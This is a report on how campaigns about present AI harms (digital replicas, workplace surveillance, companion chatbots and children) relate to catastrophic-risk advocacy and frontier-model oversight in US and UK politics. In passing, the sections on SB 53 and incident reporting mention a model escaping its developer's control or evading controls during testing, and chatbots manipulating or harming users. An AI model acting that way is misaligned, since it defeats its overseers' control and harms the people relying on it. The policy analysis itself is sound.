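# Campaigns on present AI harms and advocates of catastrophic-risk regulation: cooperation, friction and effects on frontier oversight

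## Who are these groups, and what does each want from AI law?

Since 2023, two broad kinds of organization have pressed lawmakers for rules on artificial intelligence. Catastrophic-risk advocates mainly aim to prevent mass casualties, loss of human control or human extinction from advanced AI. Present-harm groups campaign on harms that are already happening, such as AI copies of performers' voices, employers' use of software to monitor and discipline staff, and the deaths of children who had confided in chatbots. The two have signed some of the same letters and backed some of the same bills, but they also have a history of distrust and compete for legislators' limited time. In the United States, much of this activity has taken place in state legislatures.

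### Advocates of rules on frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because "most capable" is too vague for a statute, lawmakers have used computing power as a stand-in. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from shortly before the bill passed. The heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

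SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot falls far below that threshold, even if the evidence against the company is strong.

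Frontier oversight means binding public rules on the developers of frontier models, such as testing, audits, incident reports and a power to block a release. SB 53 is at the light end of that range and gives officials no power to block a release. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

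The main catastrophic-risk advocates want quite different amounts of regulation. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund, a nonpartisan advocacy organization, presents AI risk as a matter of national security. Its *Action Fund Policy Priorities* include stricter enforcement of export controls on AI chips, protection for whistleblowers, and "know-your-customer" reporting by companies that provide advanced models. The Secure AI Project and Encode, a small advocacy team, were two of the three sponsors of California's SB 53. Sponsors are outside organizations that formally promote a bill in the state legislature. Encode's *Our values and priorities* describes the law's central aim as transparency about the risks of the most capable systems. It also says that, after the governor vetoed the law's predecessor, SB 1047, the group chose a bill that could pass.

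Two other organizations go much further. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that would far surpass human abilities, until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably. More than 134,000 people have signed this call. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit founded in 2000, regards human extinction as the default outcome of the present AI race. It wants all AI development to stop until researchers solve the alignment problem (roughly, making an AI system's goals match human ones). MIRI would prefer to achieve this through a treaty, and its *Summary* (2026) outlines an example agreement of more than fifty pages that its governance team published in November 2025.

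Catastrophic-risk advocates include both people who would accept a published safety plan as a good first step and people who think only a worldwide halt would be enough. A union or parents' group that allies with some of these advocates is not necessarily allied with the rest.

### Four kinds of present-harm group

*Creative workers.* SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, represents about 160,000 actors, announcers, broadcast journalists and others. Its main legal demand is that anyone using a digital replica, an AI-made copy of a real person's voice or likeness, must first get that person's consent and pay them. Jeffrey Bennett, the union's general counsel, argues in *The NO FAKES Act is urgent, carefully crafted and constitutionally sound* that no uniform federal right currently protects people against such copying. The NO FAKES Act would create one. When senators reintroduced the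 bill, SAG-AFTRA explained that it would let people demand that platforms remove illegal clones and seek damages from those who intentionally cause harm. A Senate committee scheduled a vote on the bill for June 11, 2026, which SAG-AFTRA (2026) described as the closest it had come to becoming law.

*Labor unions.* The AFL-CIO is the largest American labor federation, with 63 unions and nearly 15 million workers, according to its announcement launching its AI program. The principles in its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) start from the position that employers should bargain collectively with workers before bringing AI into a workplace. The federation also wants human review of automated decisions, a right for workers to appeal decisions on pay, scheduling, discipline, hiring and firing, and advance notice when AI will cut jobs. Most of this would bind employers, but in one passage the federation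 also supports legal liability for AI companies whose systems harm workers or the public. The Service Employees International Union is another large union active on AI.

*Parents and child-safety organizations.* These include Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that works on children and technology, and the parents' group Parents RISE!. They mainly target companion chatbots, which people use, or companies design, for friendship, romance or emotional support. Common Sense Media (2025) sponsored AB 1064, a California bill to ban AI companions for minors. In the *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026), Common Sense Media's founder, James Steyer, backed a later bill that would limit manipulation and protect children's data, and complained that children were using these products with "no safety standards, no accountability, and no recourse".

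*Critics of companion chatbots.* These organizations overlap with the parents' groups but also act for adults, and they rely more on the courts. In fall 2024, Tech Justice Law, a public-interest litigation group, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google on behalf of Megan Garcia, in what it calls the first wrongful death case against an AI chatbot company. Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* starts from the premise that conduct that would be illegal for a human should not become immune because software carries it out. The Center for Humane Technology wants the same idea in federal statute. Its *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* praises a bill by Senators Durbin and Hawley that, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law when one causes harm.

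Several groups want a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, to apply when a chatbot does the work of a therapist or a lawyer. The term appears in professional law as well as in proposals about technology.

| Group | Harm | Preferred legal tool | Whom the tool binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk advocates | Mass casualties, loss of control, extinction | Safety plans, audits, incident reports; for some, a ban or treaty | Developers of frontier models; under a treaty, governments too |
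| Creative workers | Unauthorized digital replicas | A right to consent and payment | People and companies that make or use replicas; platforms |
| Labor unions | Job loss, surveillance, unfair automated decisions | Collective bargaining, human review, notice of job cuts | Employers, public agencies |
| Parents and child-safety organizations | Self-harm and emotional dependence among minors | Bans or limits on companion chatbots for minors | Companies that offer chatbots to children |
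| Critics of companion chatbots | Manipulation and dangerous advice | Product liability, rules on design | Companies that make or sell AI products |

### Rules on developers, products and employers

The last column of the table matters more than it may seem. Suppose a developer trains a frontier model, a small firm builds a companion app on it, and a hospital chain uses it to schedule nurses. A frontier law applies to the developer, and can apply before the public uses the model. Under SB 53, for instance, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. The companion app firm has no obligations under that law because it hasn't trained a frontier model.

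Product rules regulate what reaches the customer. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's model chatbot bill for legislators (EPIC, 2026) would restrict the use of personal data to make chatbots manipulative and companion-like, require clear notice that a chatbot is not human, and forbid chatbots to pose as a source of qualified medical or legal advice. Such rules can cover a cheap app built on an old model, but they would still allow a developer to train a far more dangerous model if nobody sold it as a companion.

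An employer rule covers decisions about workers. If software cuts a nurse's hours, the right of appeal the AFL-CIO wants would apply whether the software was a frontier model or a simple scoring formula.

These categories overlap. A large developer often sells its own chatbot and employs thousands of people, so all three kinds of rule may bind it. Product liability can also reach a frontier developer, though usually after somebody has been harmed, whereas frontier oversight tries to act beforehand. When Common Sense Media announced AB 1064, the bill included risk assessments, a product registry and incident reports, which are similar to the tools in frontier bills. Officials who learn to run such a system for children's products might later run one for frontier models, or the system might remain limited to children's products.

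### Preemption

In the United States, both Congress and the states can regulate AI. Preemption occurs when a federal law blocks or overrides state laws on the same matter, and its scope depends on the federal law's text. A federal "floor" sets a minimum standard that states may exceed, while a "ceiling" forbids them to exceed it. SAG-AFTRA, for example, says the NO FAKES Act would preserve existing state protections such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act.

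Preemption concerns both kinds of group because so many of their legal gains are state laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research center CSIS, reports that the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, citing fears of overregulation. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI rules in December 2025. A few months later, the AFL-CIO, the Service Employees International Union, the Writers Guild of America West and Encode asked Congress for "a floor, not a ceiling" in a letter reproduced in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). FLI signed after the letter had gone to Congress.

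### The quarrel of 2023

Three years earlier, such a list of names would have looked odd. In March 2023, FLI published an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures. Researchers who studied bias, discrimination and other social harms of AI sharply criticized it, objecting that it put speculative risks ahead of damage the industry was already doing.

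Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, described the dispute as it stood after about eighteen months. They set out two stereotypes, "Ethics" and "Alignment", to argue against them, but the complaints they collected were real. People on the ethics side thought the extinction scenarios lacked evidence. They saw the safety community as a narrow group, mostly well-off white men from elite universities, who had little to fear from algorithms that harm minorities. They also thought that talk of catastrophe distracts regulators and funders from current harms and helps companies recruit. Some traced the whole safety agenda to eugenics.

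People on the safety side answered that their critics dismissed the risk of uncontrollable AI without sound arguments and used ridicule instead, such as calling large language models "spicy autocorrect". Some also compared working only on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

Bristow and colleagues found that safety and ethics researchers disagreed on both factual and moral questions. Safety researchers generally expected continued progress to eventually produce autonomous systems beyond human control, while ethics researchers thought the chance of this was negligible or zero for the foreseeable future. Safety researchers also leaned toward protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers gave priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Yet both groups believed that technology companies rarely take their responsibilities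 seriously, and they supported many of the same policy proposals.

The distrust has probably faded into something like mutual neglect, at least among academics. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 research papers from the two fields, up to July 2025, and used a language model to score how far each one engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Only 32 papers were openly confrontational, and 59 made a serious attempt to connect the fields' problems. A technical paper that never mentions the other field counts as disengaged, and that silence need not mean hostility. The study also doesn't cover lobbyists or unions. The 2023 quarrel was mainly between researchers. Actors and bereaved parents came to frontier policy with fewer old grievances.

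### A division of emphasis

Some writers reject the boundary between present harms and catastrophic risk. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether it concerns bias, privacy and economic harm or terrorism and autonomous agents. They concede that safety researchers often talk and act as if bias, privacy and economic harm fell outside the field.

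Some advocacy organizations work on both present harms and catastrophic risk. Encode lists state frontier laws and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law against deepfake pornography, among its achievements, and it names children's safety as one of its three priorities. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists Common Sense Media as a supporter of SB 53. The Future of Life Institute's *Our work* page includes a campaign against deepfakes. The groups therefore differ in which issues they prioritize and which they would be least willing to give up.

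The widest joint text so far is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its endorsers include FLI, Encode, SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, Parents RISE! and Tech Justice Law. They ask for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support, and for pre-release tests of whether chatbots increase suicidal thoughts. Signing does not commit a union to spend money or call in favors for a frontier AI bill.

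### How to recognize political capacity

Whether campaigns on present harms strengthen frontier oversight depends on what they add to its political capacity, the resources a cause can use to win and keep a law. Four parts of this capacity are observable.

- **Organization and money**: members, staff, donors and budgets. The AFL-CIO has millions of members to mobilize. Encode has a small team and support from foundations, among them FLI.
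- **Lawmakers' votes**: who sponsors a bill, who votes for it and who holds firm when companies object. The California Senate passed SB 53 by 37 to 0, but a lopsided vote may reflect how far the authors had already narrowed a bill.
- **Public support**: what people favor, and how much they care. In a February 2026 survey of 1,004 likely voters by the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 73% wanted children protected from manipulative AI and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. The pollster's client has a stake in the answers, and respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements, so the figures say little about which issue would decide a vote.
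- **Legal institutions**: agencies, reporting channels, court precedents and enforcement powers that outlast a campaign. California's incident-reporting system is one example.

A campaign can add to one of these and take from another. Crowding out occurs when one issue takes attention, legislative time or money that another would have received. It is hard to prove, because a frontier bill that stalls while a chatbot bill passes might have stalled anyway. A focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that pushes an issue onto the political agenda, may have the opposite effect. The deaths that parents described to the Senate in September 2025 are an example. Lawmakers could respond with a rule on chatbots for minors, wider duties on the companies that build the models, or both.

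## Why might campaigns on present harms help or hinder frontier oversight?

### From a visible harm to a wider demand

The hope that a child's death could lead to rules on frontier models draws on the theory of focusing events, a term the political scientist John Kingdon coined in 1984. In his account, public problems, policy proposals and political conditions develop largely separately, and a new law becomes possible when somebody joins all three during a short "window of opportunity". A disaster can open that window by pushing one problem ahead of others on the government's agenda.

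Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, defined the idea narrowly enough to measure it. In *After Disaster*, he examined the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes his definition as covering events that are sudden and fairly rare, that harm or threaten a definable place or community, and that policymakers and the public learn of at virtually the same time. Birkland calls them "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract.

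Shocking events have a mixed record of prompting new laws. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but school shootings, which also draw attention, rarely change the law. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on bitterly contested issues, each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem to leave less room for others. Single events also tend to do little, and opportunities to change policy arise more often when experience of a problem accumulates.

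Deaths linked to chatbots fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event only loosely, because families, lawyers and reporters made them known one by one over many months. They may work more as symbols, and Birkland's conference paper *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) argues that the meaning of a symbol is open to contest. A parent's testimony can support the view that children should not have AI companions, or the view that the companies release systems they cannot control. Only the second view leads toward frontier oversight, and somebody has to argue for it. Birkland thinks events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends but do not create new policies by themselves.

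Some organizers are trying to link present harms to larger concerns about AI. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told the AI publication Transformer that protests over jobs, surveillance, children and data centers concern "symptoms". He sees the underlying problem as a set of investors and executives who answer to nobody. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but says in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Supporters of this approach also point to Britain's Online Safety Act, which grew well beyond the harms to children that helped produce it.

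New participants may matter as much as new arguments. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes "policy monopolies", stable arrangements that control how people define an issue and who gets access to the institutions that decide it. Policy can go unchanged for years until such a monopoly breaks down. AI companies, specialists and a few officials long dominated frontier policy, and bereaved parents could plausibly disrupt that arrangement.

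The argument is still weakest in assuming that concern about a present harm will widen into support for frontier oversight. How people frame an event narrows the solutions they consider, and a death after months of conversation with a chatbot draws attention to the chatbot. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that citizens who see AI as riskier are more supportive of safety-oriented regulation, and compared this to nuclear energy, where prominent events have shifted opinion on regulation. But the comparison is limited because a reactor accident involves the kind of machine that nuclear regulators oversee, while a companion app may run on a model far behind the frontier.

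### Legal tools that both causes can use

Laws on present harms could also help frontier regulators even if they change nobody's opinion of catastrophic risk. Officials who handle reports of chatbot harms learn to question developers, read technical logs and protect confidential sources. Legislators could later make those officials responsible for frontier models too.

Both kinds of group already ask for such tools. In *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* they jointly call for independent safety standards and a way to establish why an AI system caused harm and who is responsible. In March 2026, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on a statewide form for reporting AI harms, aimed at dangerous companion apps, according to the institute's *Statement of shared principles on AI* page. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in AI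 ethics and AI safety also share concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

How far a tool transfers between present harms and frontier risks depends on legal definitions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that the definition of an incident affects what people monitor, report and investigate. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, has a broad definition that covers cases where AI caused, or very nearly caused, real-world harm. According to the same paper, recent regulation tends to use narrower categories tied to particular harms. An incident form for companion apps would probably miss a model that evaded its developer's controls during an internal test, just as SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out a single suicide.

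The other tools also vary in how well they carry over to frontier oversight. A court ruling that AI software is a product could apply to a frontier developer as readily as to a small app company. Whistleblower protection carries over well only if the statute covers any serious danger, not just dangers to minors. Audits for self-harm and for biological weapons need different experts, but both could rely on the same legal power to inspect a company's systems.

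### Joint opposition

Blocking a bill takes less agreement than writing one. A union, a parents' group and an organization worried about extinction need only agree that a proposal would leave all of them worse off. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write that this sort of cooperation lets each side keep its own agenda and present a united front to regulators without settling deep disagreements. They also warn that problems that fall between the two agendas can be neglected.

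The standard example is the Senate's 2025 vote against a federal moratorium on state AI laws. The researcher and writer Anton Leicht credits popular opposition, voiced by figures such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, with persuading 99 senators to strike the moratorium. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), he argues that the opposition succeeded because lawmakers believed it was genuine.

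Defeating a bill that would override state AI laws protects existing laws but does not add oversight. A broad moratorium on such laws is also easy to unite against, because it threatens the priorities of both present-harms campaigners and catastrophic-risk advocates. The two groups would find it much harder to unite against a bill that overrides frontier laws but exempts rules on children.

### Crowding out and substitution

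Legislatures give AI little time. Across 33 parliaments, speech about AI and work was still below 1% of all speeches in 2026, according to *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026). A sudden event can make this scarcity worse, according to Birkland. Specialists handle many policy areas in parallel, but once an issue reaches national politics, it must wait for leaders who take up only a few large matters at a time. If those leaders choose a chatbot bill when they turn to AI, a frontier bill may have to wait.

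The counterargument is that attention isn't fixed. *Meeting the Coming Wave* also found that attention to AI and to its effects on work had both risen since 2023. A committee that has spent months on chatbots may have staff who understand developers' safety tests, which would make the next AI bill easier to prepare.

Another worry is substitution, which could happen even if lawmakers had plenty of time. If voters want them to "do something about AI", lawmakers could pass a popular measure that costs companies little, claim credit, and face less pressure to do more. Leicht thinks a vague public demand makes this easy, because many policies satisfy people who want AI regulation while doing little about catastrophic risk. Research on disasters gives this worry some support. DeLeo and colleagues caution that a new law after a disaster does not show that policymakers have learned from it, and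 many such laws simply send more money to existing institutions.

McCoy responds that Congress will act on AI regardless, and that the constituencies that organize will shape the result. On this view, lawmakers will still pass the popular measure if catastrophic-risk advocates stay away. In California, at least, a law on present harms did not displace frontier regulation, since the state enacted both a companion-chatbot law and SB 53 in 2025. This does not show whether SB 53 would have been stronger in a session without the chatbot fight.

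### Separate bargains and misdirected rules

Because the groups rank their demands differently, a company can try to satisfy one group's demands while resisting another's. It might accept parental controls, or pay performers for digital replicas, if the same bill weakens duties on frontier developers. A parents' group could take that offer in good faith, since its members joined to protect children and may get that protection years earlier.

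Repeated cooperation could make such offers less attractive. When the Future of Life Institute signed the workers' letter in the Economic Policy Institute's campaign, it supported demands outside its main aim, and it might later ask unions to return the favor. But signing a letter requires little commitment. Drafting child-safety and frontier bills to rely on the same provision would give stronger protection, because a shared provision is harder to trade away than two unrelated ones.

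Campaigns can also win rules that fail to address the danger. Leicht argues that effective safety policy must change as the technology does, while popular movements organize around fixed demands. A movement built on a pause at the level of GPT-4, or on a training threshold of 10^25 operations, would now be defending an unworkable policy. He adds that progress on extinction risk is invisible, whereas road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because they could measure their success by road deaths. He suggests that an apparent victory in AI policy can even be harmful if companies stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally.

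This objection is stronger against product rules than against public demands in general. A ban on companion chatbots for minors would not affect a model used only inside the company that developed it, but a requirement for outside inspection of all powerful models would. Supporters of broad campaigns usually propose that the public supply the pressure and specialists write the law, which may work if the specialists are involved when legislators amend the bill.

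Some critics think frontier oversight is misdirected. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) treats the rival "safety" positions that OpenAI affiliates and Anthropic support as mostly marketing, since both assume that the companies' products are extraordinarily powerful. It argues that organizers should reject that framing. People who come to AI politics through a local data center fight may therefore be suspicious of frontier bills from the start, particularly those an AI company supports.

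### The credibility objection

A group that fears extinction but campaigns about teenagers' use of chatbots may look dishonest. If officials suspect that the campaign serves an undisclosed goal, they may also discount what the group later tells them about catastrophic risk.

Leicht's explanation is that politicians pay attention to a few thousand activists because they see them as a sign of a much larger public mood. If a funder assembled those activists, they are no longer good evidence of that mood, and officials may come to doubt spontaneous support as well. He reported that senior administration officials were already tracking safety donors and dismissing input they could link to those donors. An earlier post, listed in Leicht's *Threading the Needle*, warned that obvious opportunism can hurt frontier policy's standing with both parties.

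Opponents have accused campaigns about AI of being fake or self-serving. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a partisan attack, calls Humans First a fake grassroots movement and claims that its organizers "harvested" the existing views of conservatives such as Bannon and Glenn Beck. In *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng accused "anti-AI propagandists" of presenting complex issues one-sidedly to benefit their own organizations, citing big AI companies' warnings about open-source competitors as an example. Whatever the motives, the funding that prompts such suspicion is real. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on nonprofits and grants that urged elite institutions to take existential risk seriously.

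But an organization can sincerely care about two things and say which matters more to it, as Sherman does. The objection is strongest against a group that hides its priorities or secretly funds a separate campaign. It is much weaker against a union or a parents' group that campaigned on its own issue first and later endorsed a frontier bill.

Leicht himself accepts this. He opposes a mass movement for AI safety but recommends narrow organizations that credibly represent a constituency. He names Encode as a model and suggests similar work with labor and artists. His position is therefore compatible with many present-harm campaigns, as long as safety funders do not manufacture them.

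### What should advocates talk about first?

In 2026 some advocates argued that campaigns should not open with extinction. People can believe that advanced AI might kill everyone and still do nothing, because the danger feels remote and they doubt that anything they do would help. A chatbot on a child's phone or a data center at the edge of town feels closer, and local opposition sometimes succeeds. Early trials of different messages have encouraged this view, as has research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, that research found that the public ranks existential risk last among its possible worries about AI.

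Others want a different kind of movement that works through unions, churches and town halls and stops correcting people who object to data centers for imperfect reasons. They see the concentration of wealth and power as the natural common ground. The founder of Sapiens First goes further in *A political movement will save us from extinction*, arguing that "ideological discomfort is essential for a broad coalition".

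The advocacy group ControlAI has evidence for the opposite strategy, campaigning openly about extinction and superintelligence. Alfour (2026) writes in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that advisers had told the group's staff to concentrate on "current issues", and thinks the advisers were wrong. In little more than a year, the group briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 backed its campaign. This shows that politicians will listen to the argument in a private briefing. But supporting a campaign is much easier than voting for a law that companies oppose, and the result is little evidence of what would mobilise large numbers of voters.

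In February 2026, Miller announced in *Joseph Miller's Quick takes* that PauseAI UK, which he leads, would hold a joint protest with Pull the Plug, a group that focuses mainly on current harms. He thought it would be the first coalition protest between different AI activist groups. He gave PauseAI its own sign-up page and demands to keep the messages distinct. He wrote that most people in AI safety favored such coalitions in theory but had misgivings about actual partners.

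Some feared a "conflationary alliance". *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (Critch, 2023) introduced the term for an alliance that holds together because its members use one word to mean different things. "AI safety" could easily become such a word.

Others objected that discussing present harms unrelated to the core alignment problem distracts listeners. Listeners need to understand that companies are trying to build systems more capable than any human, that nobody knows how to control such systems reliably, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down. People tend to picture a somewhat better chatbot instead, and a speech about today's chatbots may reinforce that impression.

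Much of the disagreement depends on which law people think is necessary. If audits and incident reports would substantially reduce the danger, advocates mainly need votes, and it matters little why each voter agrees. If only an international halt would be enough, supporters must accept enormous sacrifices, which they are unlikely to do without understanding what the halt is for. People who think a halt is necessary therefore have good reason to be wary of a coalition that grows quickly by campaigning on issues other than catastrophic risk.

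Job losses divide advocates for similar reasons. Fear of mass unemployment could ally unions and much of the public with people who fear extinction. It could also take up all the available attention, or produce leaders who regard catastrophe as a distraction. Severe unemployment may arrive only after AI systems have begun to improve themselves, which some advocates would consider too late.

A reader's comment in *AI safety policy won't go on like this* said that strategies for not being killed are about the least appealing thing a politician could talk about. The reply was that extinction is "still the thing I care about". Both can be true, because caring about extinction doesn't make it a persuasive topic for politicians.

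### Climate campaigning and party politics

Climate activists have faced a comparable problem for decades. They linked a distant global danger to things people could see and smell, such as traffic pollution, and brought very different organizations into one movement. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers, a research consultant with Social Change Lab, attributes this to a shared goal of slowing and reversing global heating. Sharing that goal allowed activists to disagree about tactics.

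The comparison is only partly encouraging for AI, because cutting traffic pollution often cuts carbon emissions too, whereas keeping a teenager away from a companion app does not make the next frontier model easier to control. Rogers doubts that AI groups have a common goal yet, though she thinks regular meetings might produce one. PauseAI US addresses this by accepting members with any worry about AI, as long as they support its proposed pause.

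Climate policy became a partisan cause in the United States. Felix de Simone, an organizing director at PauseAI US who came from environmental policy, told Transformer that AI campaigners must avoid the same outcome "at all costs". If voters come to see AI regulation as part of a general left-wing program, conservative legislators who might have supported frontier oversight would have a reason to oppose it. A reader also warned Transformer that a purely left-wing movement would not move a right-wing administration.

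Parliamentary speeches suggest that some division over AI regulation along party lines has begun. *Meeting the Coming Wave* found that radical-left parties were the clearest advocates of regulation and restriction in debates about AI and work. Opposition parties across the spectrum also leaned more toward regulation than governing parties did, so part of the pattern may reverse when governments change. American campaigners have worked hard to build a coalition across party lines. The signatories of the Pro-Human declaration include the progressive group Public Citizen alongside Bannon and Beck, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*.

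Campaigns on present harms could help or hinder frontier oversight, and much may depend on which harm they choose. Child safety attracts conservatives as well as progressives, while workplace rules and collective bargaining are already partisan issues in the United States.

### What one would expect to observe

Each argument predicts something that votes, bill texts, letters or public statements could reveal.

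| Argument | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A visible harm widens into a demand for oversight | Parents or lawmakers who began with chatbots later push for duties on frontier developers | Their demands stop at products for minors |
| Legal tools serve both causes | Officials extend an existing reporting or audit system to frontier models | Each law creates separate offices and incompatible definitions |
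| Joint opposition blocks bad bills | Groups keep opposing a bill after it exempts their own issue | Opposition collapses after an exemption |
| Crowding out | A sponsor or committee delays a frontier bill to make room for a present-harm bill | Both advance together, or company lobbying explains the delay |
| Substitution | Lawmakers cite a chatbot law as a reason to do no more | The same lawmakers return with frontier bills |
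| Separate bargains | A deal grants protections to one group and weakens frontier duties | Groups refuse the deal, or win both |
| Misdirected rules | New duties leave internally used frontier models untouched | Drafters cover those models in the same law |
| Lost credibility | Officials dismiss testimony by pointing to hidden aims or funders | Established unions and parents' groups vouch for their allies |
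| Capture by one party | Votes on frontier bills split along party lines after a campaign joins | Support remains mixed |

Some of these are hard to tell apart at first. A state that passes a chatbot law and no frontier law could be substituting one for the other or starting to build shared tools, and only the next legislative session or two will show which. Birkland looked for an event's effects in the two years after it, and some effects take much longer, but by December 2026 only fifteen months had passed since parents testified to the Senate.

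## What do experiments show about how the public weighs present and catastrophic harms?

Frontier advocates worry that chatbot bills will crowd out frontier bills, but critics of the extinction debate had already made the opposite complaint, that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the people AI already harms. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee similarly thought fears for human existence were exaggerated. The committee would not rule catastrophe out, but it did not want those fears to distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation material.

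### The distraction argument

Critics have mostly made this complaint in editorials and interviews, so its logic is often left unstated. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt it as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Public discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - hype about AI and investment in it increase;
   - technology executives dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation;
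   - AI companies steer public discussion toward future risks;
   - political leaders concentrate their bills on possible future developments.
2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

**Conclusion**: discussion of existential risk distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so the dispute is about evidence. Each part of the first premise is true only if the pattern exists and talk of extinction causes it. The second premise is true only if attention is scarce, so that more attention to one danger means less for another.

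Swoboda and colleagues think the evidence is weak on almost every point. Investment in generative AI rose sharply to $25.2 billion in 2023, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the new fear of extinction. AI executives are prominent in policy debates, as tobacco and energy executives were, but those industries usually played down risks. Companies also respond quickly to embarrassing failures now, as when Google took an image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk.

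They are more cautious about the second premise. They argue that attention is not always zero-sum and that a rule aimed at current harms may also reduce future ones, but they accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about bias might spend a safety budget on cleaning training data, which someone worried about loss of control might regard as useless.

One of the paper's seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, so the paper is not a neutral assessment. Its weakest step is its inference from growth in interest. Interest in AI ethics held steady or rose while talk of extinction spread, but ChatGPT probably increased both, and interest in ethics might have risen faster without the competition. Trends alone can't show whether it would have, but an experiment can settle part of the question by changing what people read and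 measuring what they then worry about.

### Do warnings of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi, both political scientists, registered their hypotheses before collecting data.

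The experiment had four groups. Three read five headlines with short opening texts, one group on existential threats from AI, one on immediate dangers such as bias and misinformation, and one on AI's benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated several possible outcomes of AI, mainly on AI's capability to cause each outcome, the likelihood of the outcome within ten years, and its impact if it happened. The researchers added the likelihood and impact questions after the first experiment, when they realized that the capability question might mix the two.

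The table shows how much the existential headlines changed average ratings compared with the control group. The P values are adjusted for the 69 hypotheses tested across the three experiments. By convention, researchers treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 on a 1–5 scale (adjusted P below 0.01) | – | +0.25 on a 1–5 scale (0.01); +0.31 on a 1–10 scale (0.25) |
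| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 on a 1–5 scale (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 on a 1–5 scale (0.22); +0.14 on a 1–10 scale (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | – | +0.36 on a 1–10 scale (0.37) | +0.07 on a 1–10 scale (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | – | −0.42 on a 1–10 scale (0.051) | +0.11 on a 1–10 scale (0.67) |

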